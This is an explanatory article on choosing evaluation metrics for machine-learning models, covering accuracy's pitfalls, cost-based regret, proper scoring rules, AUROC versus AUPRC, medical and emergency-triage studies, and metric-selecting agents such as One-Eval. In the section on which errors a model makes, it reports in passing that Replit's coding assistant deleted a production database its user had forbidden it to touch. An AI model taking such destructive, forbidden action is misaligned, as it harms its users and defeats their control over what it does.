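# Choosing metrics to fit the task, and reporting more than one score, in model evaluation

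## Background: what a single accuracy figure leaves out

Model evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model does a given job. An evaluator picks a task, such as spotting tumours on scans or answering chemistry questions, and runs the model on a test set, which is a collection of cases whose right answers the evaluator already knows. A metric is a rule that turns the model's outputs on the test set into a number, which the evaluator then reports. The best-known metric is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US government's standards agency, points out that accuracy is often the only metric reported.

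NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation results. Developers read them too. Different readers want to choose a model, approve or block a release, catch regressions (a new version doing worse than the old one) or decide what to fix next.

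How much a score counts in those decisions varies. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy who had used benchmarks (public test sets with a fixed metric) or had decided against them. All of them used scores to compare models. One described a team working late nights to substitute another version of the model after a score fell just before a release. A very bad score could end a project, which one interviewee called a "hammer blow". A good score had less influence, and one software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. The sample is small and entirely from the United States, but the pattern makes sense, since a low score is a reason to investigate and a buyer who sees a high one still wonders what is behind it.

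### The basic metrics

Most of the common metrics for yes/no tasks come from four counts. Call a case positive if it has the property of interest, such as a tumour. A true positive is a positive case that the model marks positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it misses. A false positive is a false alarm. A true negative is a negative case that the model correctly marks negative. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table of these counts, and four metrics follow from it directly:

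- Accuracy is the true positives plus the true negatives, divided by all cases.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of positive cases that the model finds.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model marks negative.
- Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right.

Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no, so the evaluator has to set a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which a case counts as positive. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial built on constructed data, shows how much this choice matters by applying several thresholds to the same model's scores. At a threshold of 0.568, the model found 78% of the positive cases, and 70% of its positive predictions were correct. At 0.280, it found 95% of the positive cases, but only 35% of its positive predictions were correct.

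AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% should turn out positive.

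A model can rank cases well and still give bad probabilities. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of the predictions for the same 5,000 cases: calibrated, underconfident and overconfident. All three had an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 76.9%. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was about 1 percentage point in the calibrated version, 11 in the underconfident one and 9 in the overconfident one. This gap doesn't matter to someone who only needs a ranked list, but it does matter to a doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 30%".

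### Two models, 1,000 cases

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, 50 of them positive. Model A labels every case negative. Model B correctly identifies 40 of the positive cases and mislabels 95 negative cases as positive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 40 |
| False negatives | 50 | 10 |
| False positives | 0 | 95 |
| True negatives | 950 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 89.5% |
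| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined (no alarms) | 29.6% |

By accuracy A comes first, although A finds nothing.

The reason is arithmetic. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights are the shares of positive and negative cases in the test set. If π is the share of positive cases (the prevalence), then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

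Here π is 0.05, so Model B's accuracy is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.895, and Model A's is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. A model's results on the 50 positive cases can change its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

Counting the cases where A and B disagree gives the same answer. B is right on 40 cases where A is wrong, and wrong on 95 where A is right, a difference of 55 cases, or 5.5 points. So a model can beat "always no" on accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. That is an odd requirement for a screening test, where a hospital may gladly recall two or three healthy people to find one sick one. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, but whether B's false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

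This mistake goes back at least to 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full table. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 called for a tornado, and 28 of those were right. Another 23 tornadoes came without a forecast. Finley was therefore correct 96.6% of the time, but forecasting "no tornado" on every occasion would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives the same comparison. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that critics responded within six months of Finley's paper. Yet Finley's forecasts had some value, since they caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes.

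Few people would knowingly deploy a model that always predicts "no". The practical risk is a trained model that looks strong because most cases are easy negatives. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a standard random forest classifier on a bank's real marketing records, in which few customers take up the offer. Its accuracy was 90.3% and its AUROC was 0.916, but its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.446. This coefficient measures the correlation between predicted and actual labels, and is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guessing.

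Replacing accuracy with a better single number still leaves out information. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives A 50% and B 85%. That order seems sensible, but the 85% doesn't show that about 70% of B's alarms are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns software for detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that even a modest false-positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when the disease is rare. Baygin and colleagues reported precision for the same sensitivity and specificity as Model B. It was 88.9% when half of the cases were positive and 0.8% when one in a thousand was positive, while balanced accuracy stayed at 85%.

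### Which errors, where, and why

A single number discards three kinds of information: which errors the model makes, where it makes them and why.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors a model makes, and errors differ in severity as well as in kind (misses versus false alarms). Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, give the example of a model that grades how serious a disease is. Grading a severe case as mild is far worse than being off by one step, but accuracy counts each as one wrong answer. Errors differ even more in severity with AI agents, which take actions such as editing files or placing orders. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake the same as deleting files. They cite a real case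 in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had forbidden it.

Accuracy also leaves out how confident a model is in each prediction. On a dataset that rates cars, Liu and colleagues found that a decision tree beat a random forest on accuracy, 91.7% to 90.4%. But the tree did much worse on log loss, which heavily penalizes predictions that are both confident and wrong. It scored 3.00 and the forest 0.34, where lower is better. The tree made fewer mistakes but made them with extreme confidence, so the forest would be the better choice for anyone who planned to act on the probabilities.

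A model's errors may cluster in one slice of the test set, meaning a subset of cases that share a describable property. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that evaluators usually report only a model, a benchmark and a score, even though most benchmarks have parts. MATH, a set of mathematics problems, covers algebra, number theory and geometry, which differ in difficulty, so a buyer who needs geometry learns little from the overall score. An average can also mislead when some slices have many more cases than others. Reinke and colleagues illustrate this with a medical test set in which one patient supplied far more images than the other four. The model did well on that patient's images, so the overall average was high despite poorer results on the other patients.

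Errors can also cluster on particular questions or scatter from one attempt to the next. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table problems, and more between attempts at the same question on the logic problems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that two agents can have identical accuracy but leave their developers with different options. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can fix those tasks or route them elsewhere, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

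The causes of errors are the hardest thing to recover from a single accuracy figure. A model may get a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, because it misread the instruction, or because it gave the right answer in a format that the grading script could not read. Each cause needs a different fix. Sometimes the test itself is wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that confidently did a task correctly could be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, and so look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent's predictability scores improved. A diagnostic signal is a measurement that helps explain such failures but is not the target of the evaluation, such as the share of answers that the script could read.

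These three kinds of information also take different amounts of work to obtain. An evaluator who computed accuracy on a yes/no task already has the four counts, so showing which errors occurred takes a few extra lines. Showing where they occurred requires a description of every test case. To find out why they occurred, a person or another model has to read the outputs.

### Why single figures persist

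A single number takes few resources to produce and is easy to compare and repeat. NIST says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A shared score also gives developers a clear target and everyone a common reference. As one researcher told Hardy and colleagues, "The whole community knows you measure the same thing". People who defend headline scores, the single numbers used to rank or advertise models, have other arguments too, some of them reasonable.

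Evaluators also sometimes choose metrics out of habit. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the answer was common practice in the field. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* (2026) that deciding to automate grading can steer evaluators towards what a machine can easily score and away from what they set out to measure.

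### Matching the metrics to the task

The alternative is a metric suite, a set of metrics that the evaluator chooses together for one task and one purpose. The purpose matters as much as the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software. A company afraid of overlooking strong candidates should prioritize recall, while one swamped with unsuitable applications should prioritize precision, even if the software and the applicants are the same.

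A sensible set of metrics for a hospital considering Model B might start with sensitivity, precision and the number of alarms per 1,000 patients. If doctors will see the model's probabilities, the set also needs a measure of calibration. The hospital would probably also want separate results for each scanner or age group, and some of the ten missed cases with notes on what went wrong.

Finding a suitable set of metrics is still largely manual work. *Choosing a metric for your task*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, says that no single metric fits every case. It sorts metrics into generic ones such as accuracy, task-specific ones such as those for translation, and dataset-specific ones. Its suggestions for finding a task-specific metric include checking leaderboards and recent papers to see what others report. This is quick, but it can also spread poor choices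 of metric from one paper to the next.

Metric recommendation means proposing a set of metrics based on the task type and the purpose of the evaluation, using either written rules or a model. In *One-Eval*, a system of language-model agents that plans and runs evaluations, Shen, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the term to include proposing a matching report structure, with breakdowns, slices and diagnostic signals. The report structure is easy to neglect. If an evaluator replaces accuracy with sensitivity, precision and a calibration measure but reports only one row of averages, the reader learns which errors the model makes but not where they occur or why.

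## Deriving a metric from the decision and the cost of errors

Whether Model B's 40 detections are worth its 95 false alarms depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Once someone puts a number on that comparison, much of the choice of metric follows by arithmetic. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) describe the method for yes/no classifiers in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Much of the mathematics is decades old, but they bring it into one framework and add a score for people who know only roughly how bad each kind of error is.

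### The cost ratio and regret

The framework uses a cost model that Ångström proposed in 1922 for weather warnings. Acting on an alarm costs C, whether the alarm is right or wrong. Failing to act on a positive case causes a larger loss, L, so the cost ratio c = C/L lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an untreated disease does ten times as much harm as its treatment, so c is 0.1. If the harm of the untreated disease, L, is set to 1, treating a healthy person does 0.1 of needless harm. Missing a sick person does 1, but even with a perfect model that person would have had 0.1 of harm from treatment, so the miss is 0.9 worse than perfect prediction, or as bad as nine false alarms. In general, a false positive has weight c and a false negative has weight 1 − c.

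Regret is the average cost of a model's errors compared with perfect prediction:

regret = c × (false positives ÷ all cases) + (1 − c) × (false negatives ÷ all cases).

At c = 0.1, Model A's regret is 0.9 × 0.050 = 0.045, and Model B's is 0.1 × 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.0185. The table adds other cost ratios and a third option, in which the hospital recalls everyone without using a model.

| Cost ratio c | False alarms as bad as one miss | Regret, Model A (no alarms) | Regret, Model B | Regret, recall everyone |
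|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.0495 | 0.0109 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.0450 | 0.0185 | 0.0950 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.0350 | 0.0355 | 0.2850 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0525 | 0.4750 |

B beats A whenever c is below about 0.30, which is B's precision (40 out of 135). In general, a model does better than raising no alarms exactly when its precision is above c. Accuracy is the case c = 0.5, which is why a model needs more than 50% precision to beat raising no alarms on accuracy. There is also a lower limit on c. Of the 865 patients B clears, 10 are positive, or about 1.2%, so if c is below 0.012 the hospital would do better to recall everyone than to use B.

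The same reasoning gives the decision threshold. If a patient has probability p of being positive, raising an alarm has an expected cost of c × (1 − p), and staying silent has an expected cost of (1 − c) × p. The alarm has the lower expected cost when p is above c. So the best threshold for a calibrated model is c, and a hospital with c = 0.1 should act on any risk of 10% or more. If the model is badly calibrated, the best threshold differs from c, and finding it amounts to recalibrating the model.

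Medical researchers often use net benefit, which is true positives per patient minus false positives per patient, with the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, c/(1 − c). For B at c = 0.1, this is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. B is therefore worth as much as a model that finds 29 positive cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. A's net benefit is zero. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the prevalence minus regret/(1 − c), so the two measures rank models identically at any one cost ratio.

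### What familiar metrics assume about costs

Several familiar metrics measure regret, either at one cost ratio or averaged over many. They differ in how they weight the cost ratios.

Accuracy, the simplest of these metrics, equals 1 − 2 × regret at c = 0.5, which for Model B is 1 − 2 × 0.0525 = 0.895. Anyone who picks a model by accuracy has fixed c at 0.5, usually without saying so. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this choice treats imprisoning an innocent person and releasing a guilty one as equally bad, which conflicts with most legal and ethical traditions.

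The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative). It doesn't look like a statement about costs, but it is one. Take a negative case to which the model gives a probability of 0.3. A user whose threshold equals c will raise a false alarm whenever c is below 0.3, at a cost of c. Averaging that cost over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives 0.3²/2, which is half the squared error. The same holds for positive cases, so the Brier score is twice the average regret when every cost ratio counts equally. (The theorem in the main text of the paper omits the factor of two, which the proof in the appendix includes. It makes no difference to rankings.)

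Log loss also averages regret, but it weights each cost ratio c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a cost ratio of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Log loss therefore suits decisions in which one kind of error is often far worse than the other.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. This is because both scores average regret over cost ratios. True probabilities lead to the best decision at every ratio, so no other predictions can have a lower expected regret on average.

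AUROC is a stranger case. Hand showed in 2009 that for a calibrated model

AUROC = 1 − (average regret) ÷ (2π(1 − π)),

where π is the prevalence and the average runs over cost ratios drawn from the model's own scores. In a calibrated model the average score equals the prevalence. If a disease affects 5% of patients, the cost ratios behind AUROC therefore average 0.05, as if one miss were as bad as 19 false alarms. If it affects one patient in a thousand, they average 0.001. Nobody chose these numbers, and the rarity of a disease has no bearing on how much harm a miss does. Two models with different scores also get different costs, even when they serve the same patients.

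This objection matters if one uses AUROC to judge how good the decisions will be. Using AUROC only to measure how well a model ranks cases doesn't require specifying the costs of errors.

### Two questions that select a metric

Flores and colleagues turn this into a procedure with two questions. Can the user decide each case separately, or act on only a fixed number of cases, K? Does the user know the decision threshold when choosing the model, or have only a rough idea?

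| | Each case decided separately | Only the top K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |
| Threshold known | Net benefit (accuracy if c = 0.5) | Precision or recall among the top K |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold.

K matters because a limit on capacity can make the costs irrelevant to comparing models. Suppose a hospital can follow up exactly K patients, and P patients are positive. A model that puts TP true positives in its top K has K − TP false positives and P − TP misses. If a false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the total cost is c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP), which simplifies to cK + (1 − c)P − TP. Only the last term depends on the model, so the hospital can compare models by counting the sick patients each puts in its top K, without settling how bad a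 miss is.

When each case gets its own decision, there is no such shortcut. Somebody has to supply c, or at least a range for it.

Most researchers don't seem to choose metrics this way. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules.

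Flores and colleagues see a mismatch here because they think most real deployments involve separate decisions with an uncertain threshold. Their counts look reasonable, since a stronger model rechecked the papers that included classifiers and the researchers spot-checked a handful by hand. The claim about deployments has less support. The stronger model's results suggested that nearly all the decisions were separate, but the researchers left this out of their summary because that judgment required more complex reasoning. Many conference papers also compare training methods with no particular deployment in mind, so they have no cost ratio to get right.

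### Decision curves and the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over every possible cost ratio, including many that nobody holds. A doctor might reasonably set the threshold for a biopsy at a 5% or 20% risk, but hardly at 90%, yet the Brier score gives these thresholds equal weight. Assel and colleagues preferred decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over the range of thresholds that doctors would consider.

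Their simulated example shows the problem clearly. Flores and colleagues reproduced it with a million cases, a fifth of them positive. Some of the rows are below. Lower is better for both Brier scores, and higher is better for net benefit.

| Test or rule | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score limited to 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
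| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Call everyone positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Call everyone negative | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Calling everyone negative has a better ordinary Brier score (0.20) than the highly sensitive test (0.41). But at a threshold of 5%, the highly sensitive test has the highest net benefit, while calling everyone negative has a net benefit of zero.

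Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the scoring rule. They average regret only over a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b, as in the last column. The evaluator first clips every prediction to the range, so that with limits of 5% and 20% a prediction of 60% becomes 20%. This loses nothing relevant, since both predictions lead to the same action at every threshold in the range. The evaluator then computes the Brier score of the clipped predictions, subtracts the score that the true labels would get after the same clipping, and divides by b − a.

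The limited score ranks the highly sensitive test first and calling everyone negative last, much as net benefit at 5% does. The main difference is that it ranks calling everyone positive lower, as a score covering the whole range should, because that strategy does well at 5% but is worthless at 20%.

Averaging net benefit over the range would be simpler, but Flores and colleagues object that net benefit fixes the value of a true positive and lets only the harm of a false alarm vary. Patients who agree on the value of survival may still disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, which also changes what a correct treatment is worth to them. In practice, this may not matter much over a narrow range, because averaging net benefit weights regret by 1/(1 − c), which varies by less than a fifth between thresholds of 5% and 20%.

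The range of cost ratios used to score models can change which one ranks first. Doctors disagree about when a woman's risk of breast cancer justifies preventive treatment with tamoxifen, and they use thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on a large screening dataset, including one they had trained to work well around 2%. Over all cost ratios, that model was the worst of the four, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with about 18% less regret. This is a single dataset on which no model had an AUROC much above 0.6, and a model trained for thresholds around 2% would be expected to do well there. Still, a clinic that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model best suited to its decision.

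### Which measures to trust in medicine

A clinic considering whether to adopt a model needs to know more than which candidate is best. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a disease or outcome. Their co-authors include Vickers, a critic of the Brier score. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 with the same main recommendations.

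They judged each measure by two criteria. First, it should be proper, meaning that a wrong model's expected score can't be better than that of the true probabilities. Second, it should have a clear focus, either describing statistical performance alone or evaluating decisions with the costs of errors properly taken into account. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

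Accuracy is an improper score at most thresholds that matter in medicine, because a model that underestimates risk can score higher than one that reports it correctly. Suppose doctors treat patients at a 10% risk or higher, and a group of patients has a true risk of 30%. If a model reports 30%, doctors correctly treat the whole group, but the model's accuracy is only 30% because the other 70% don't have the condition. If a model wrongly reports 5%, doctors treat no one, and its accuracy is 70%.

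F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It has the same problem with properness. It also leaves out true negatives, which implies a judgement about what matters without basing it on costs. F1 therefore depends on which class is called positive. Model B's F1 is 0.43, but it rises to 0.94 if the hospital relabels "healthy" as the positive class and changes nothing else.

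Van Calster and colleagues recommend four outputs as the core of any report on such a model:

- AUROC, to show how well the model separates patients with and without the condition.
- A calibration plot, which sets predicted risks against observed frequencies.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit plotted as a decision curve.
- A plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

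Poor separation suggests that the model needs better inputs, and poor calibration suggests that the probabilities need adjusting for this group of patients. Net benefit measures whether using the model would lead to better decisions, which neither of the other two shows. Sensitivity, specificity and precision can be included as extra description. Overall scores, such as the Brier score, are less informative about a single model but more useful for choosing between several. The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest, since Flores and colleagues are mostly concerned with choosing between models.

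The worked example, ADNEX, is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data covered 894 patients, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. After talking to clinicians in several countries, the researchers chose a range of thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs. A threshold of 40% means accepting up to three unnecessary operations for every two that patients need.

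At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have a net benefit of about 0.43, because nearly half of these patients had cancer. Since false alarms count one-ninth as much as misses at this threshold, the difference of 0.014 is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 patients an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. ADNEX also did better than treating everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

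Calibration was worse, with 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. When the researchers adjusted its probabilities to fit the data, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy, F1 and most other summary measures of yes/no classifications got markedly worse. The corrected model flagged more patients at the 10% threshold, so it missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. An evaluator who relied on accuracy would have rejected the correction, because accuracy counts the two errors equally, whereas the doctors had agreed that one missed cancer was as bad as nine false alarms.

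### AUROC or AUPRC when positives are rare

Van Calster and colleagues' choice of AUROC goes against many guides, which recommend AUPRC when positive cases are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) note that precision falls as positives get rarer, even at the same sensitivity and specificity. In their example, it drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when the share of positives falls from half to a quarter. A ROC plot shows only sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so a reader relying on it will miss the drop. Liu and colleagues gave much the same advice in 2026.

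*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two metrics differ. Both can be calculated by using each positive case's score as a threshold and finding the false-positive rate, which is the share of negatives that score above it. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of all cases that score above the same threshold, averages the results, multiplies that average by the share of negatives in the data, and subtracts the product from 1. The share of negatives is the same for every model.

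Because of the division, a given rise in the false-positive rate counts 50 times as much at a threshold that 1% of cases exceed as at one that half of them exceed. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to fixing mistakes near the top of the ranking, while AUROC weights every swap of two neighbouring cases equally. Whether mistakes at the top deserve more weight depends on the use, not on how rare the positives are. They do if someone will act only on the highest-scoring cases and false alarms do a lot of harm. If misses are the main worry, the positive cases near the bottom of the ranking matter more.

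AUPRC can also favour some groups over others. If a condition is more common in one group, that group supplies more of the high scores, and improvements there raise AUPRC the most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people were positive. Selecting changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting them by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic of two simulations the ranking in the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, the results matched the theory where the groups' positive rates differed more and were mixed where the rates were similar.

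Van Calster and colleagues reject the advice for medical models on somewhat different grounds. They argue that switching metrics because a condition is rare confuses its prevalence in the population with the costs of errors, which depend on the treatment decision. AUPRC also leaves out true negatives, who in medicine are patients spared an unnecessary procedure. They make an exception for tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives can't be counted.

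A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out. But their example compares precision at one threshold, and a hospital that knows its threshold can report precision and net benefit there. AUPRC would average precision over many thresholds that the hospital will never use.

### Emergency triage with language models

Language models give advice as well as probabilities, and advice implies a cost ratio even when nobody has stated one. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written patient cases. It failed to send more than half of the clear emergencies to an emergency department. That rate alone can't show whether the model failed to recognize the emergencies or recognized them but had too high a threshold for referral.

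Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to tell them apart. Their main analysis covered 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies, and excluded cases where doctors were unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. They ran six language models at three reasoning settings each. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. From the two sets of answers they could estimate the threshold, and so the cost ratio, that best explained each model's advice. They then repeated the advice query with the costs stated in plain language at seven levels, from a miss being 100 times as serious as an unnecessary referral (c of about 0.01) to the reverse (c of about 0.99).

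ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. The probabilities from that model and three larger ones, all at high reasoning settings, ranked the cases very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Without instructions about the cost of errors, the larger models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

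Accuracy would give a misleading comparison here. A model at the worse end of both ranges would catch 94% of emergencies and have a false-alarm rate of 28%. Its accuracy on these cases would be 74%, against 85% for ChatGPT Health. But if a missed emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral (c = 1/6), its regret would be lower, at 0.047 against 0.063.

Telling GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from an unstated reluctance to refer. That seems broadly right, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lowering a threshold normally produces more unnecessary referrals, so catching more emergencies without that increase suggests that the model's advice had been inconsistent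 with its own probabilities. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they couldn't test ChatGPT Health because that version was no longer available and OpenAI hadn't published its instructions.

The 64 emergencies also appear to represent only four medical situations, because each written case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. A larger analysis of 1,248 cases included 640 emergencies, counting the uncertain cases as emergencies. Its AUROCs were lower, at 0.88 to 0.94. In that analysis, stating the costs raised GPT-5-mini's share of emergencies caught by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

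Stating the costs worked better for some models than others. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated costs closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their advice when reasoning was off or minimal. Claude models adjusted their advice in the right direction but not enough, especially when the stated costs were extreme. Yamin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model at several cost ratios and checking whether its advice changes to match.

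Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, so a hospital couldn't just set the threshold equal to c. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the hospital have its clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state how many unnecessary referrals they would accept to avoid one miss. It can then try different thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and its probabilities keep the same relation to outcomes. The hospital would need to recheck both conditions from time to time.

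## Language-model agents that select metrics and write reports

To derive a metric from how harmful each kind of error is, someone has to know the decision, the task and the available metrics. Researchers have started building language-model agents to do part of this work. The user describes what they want to find out, and the agent picks the metrics, runs the evaluation and writes up the results.

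The simplest approach is to ask a model a single question. In *CaLLM* (2026), a system that adapts a language model to a stream of new tasks, the model reads each task's prompt and names one of four metrics. If its answer contains none of the four names, the system uses accuracy. Larger systems split the work into stages. The evaluation agent in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) has separate stages for customizing metrics and writing the report. *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* describes two agents for checking cancer-detection models. One summarizes research on disparities between patients, and the other recommends which fairness metrics to use and which patient groups to compare.

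Two systems, One-Eval and ModelAuditor, come with published prompts, so it is possible to follow what they do step by step.

### How One-Eval turns a request into a plan

One-Eval, which Shen and colleagues released in March 2026, tests language models on public benchmarks. It first converts the user's request into a form with seven fields, including the subject areas, any benchmarks the user named, the model to test, and free text for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. One-Eval then searches a local collection of 77 benchmarks that are known to run without errors. If too few match the request, it also searches the datasets on Hugging Face. The user can edit the resulting list or approve it unchanged.

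The next step is schema mapping. Benchmarks store questions and answers under different column names, so One-Eval identifies the columns that hold the question and the correct answer. It also selects which part of the dataset to use, preferring the test portion if there is one.

Only then does it choose metrics, from three sources in order of priority:

1. If the benchmark's settings already specify metrics, One-Eval uses those. A user can override the automatic choice this way.
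2. Otherwise, a language model reads a description of the task and some sample questions. It also gets a list of the metrics in One-Eval's library, with rules for using them, and proposes a set.
3. If the model doesn't return a usable answer, One-Eval falls back on fixed rules or a minimal default set.

The model labels each metric as primary, secondary or diagnostic. In the prompt's example for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the primary metric is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and a secondary metric is the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

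Once the model under test has answered the questions, One-Eval calculates the scores and writes a report with three levels. An overview charts the model's abilities. A failure analysis sorts the wrong answers by type of error and compares the lengths of right and wrong answers. Tables of individual cases let the reader see the failures behind a score.

Shen and colleagues trace one real request from a user who wanted to check broad general knowledge and "some light reasoning". One-Eval recorded the subject areas as text and reasoning. Its plan included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and MATH-500. For GSM8K, it selected the test portion and mapped the "question" column to the input and the "answer" column to the target. TruthfulQA has no test portion, so One-Eval used the validation portion and mapped a column of several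 acceptable answers.

The published trace ends there, before any metrics or report. The metric prompt uses GSM8K as an example, so it indicates what would probably come next. The primary metric is whether the number in the answer matches the correct one, and the diagnostic metric is the share of responses from which the grading script could extract an answer.

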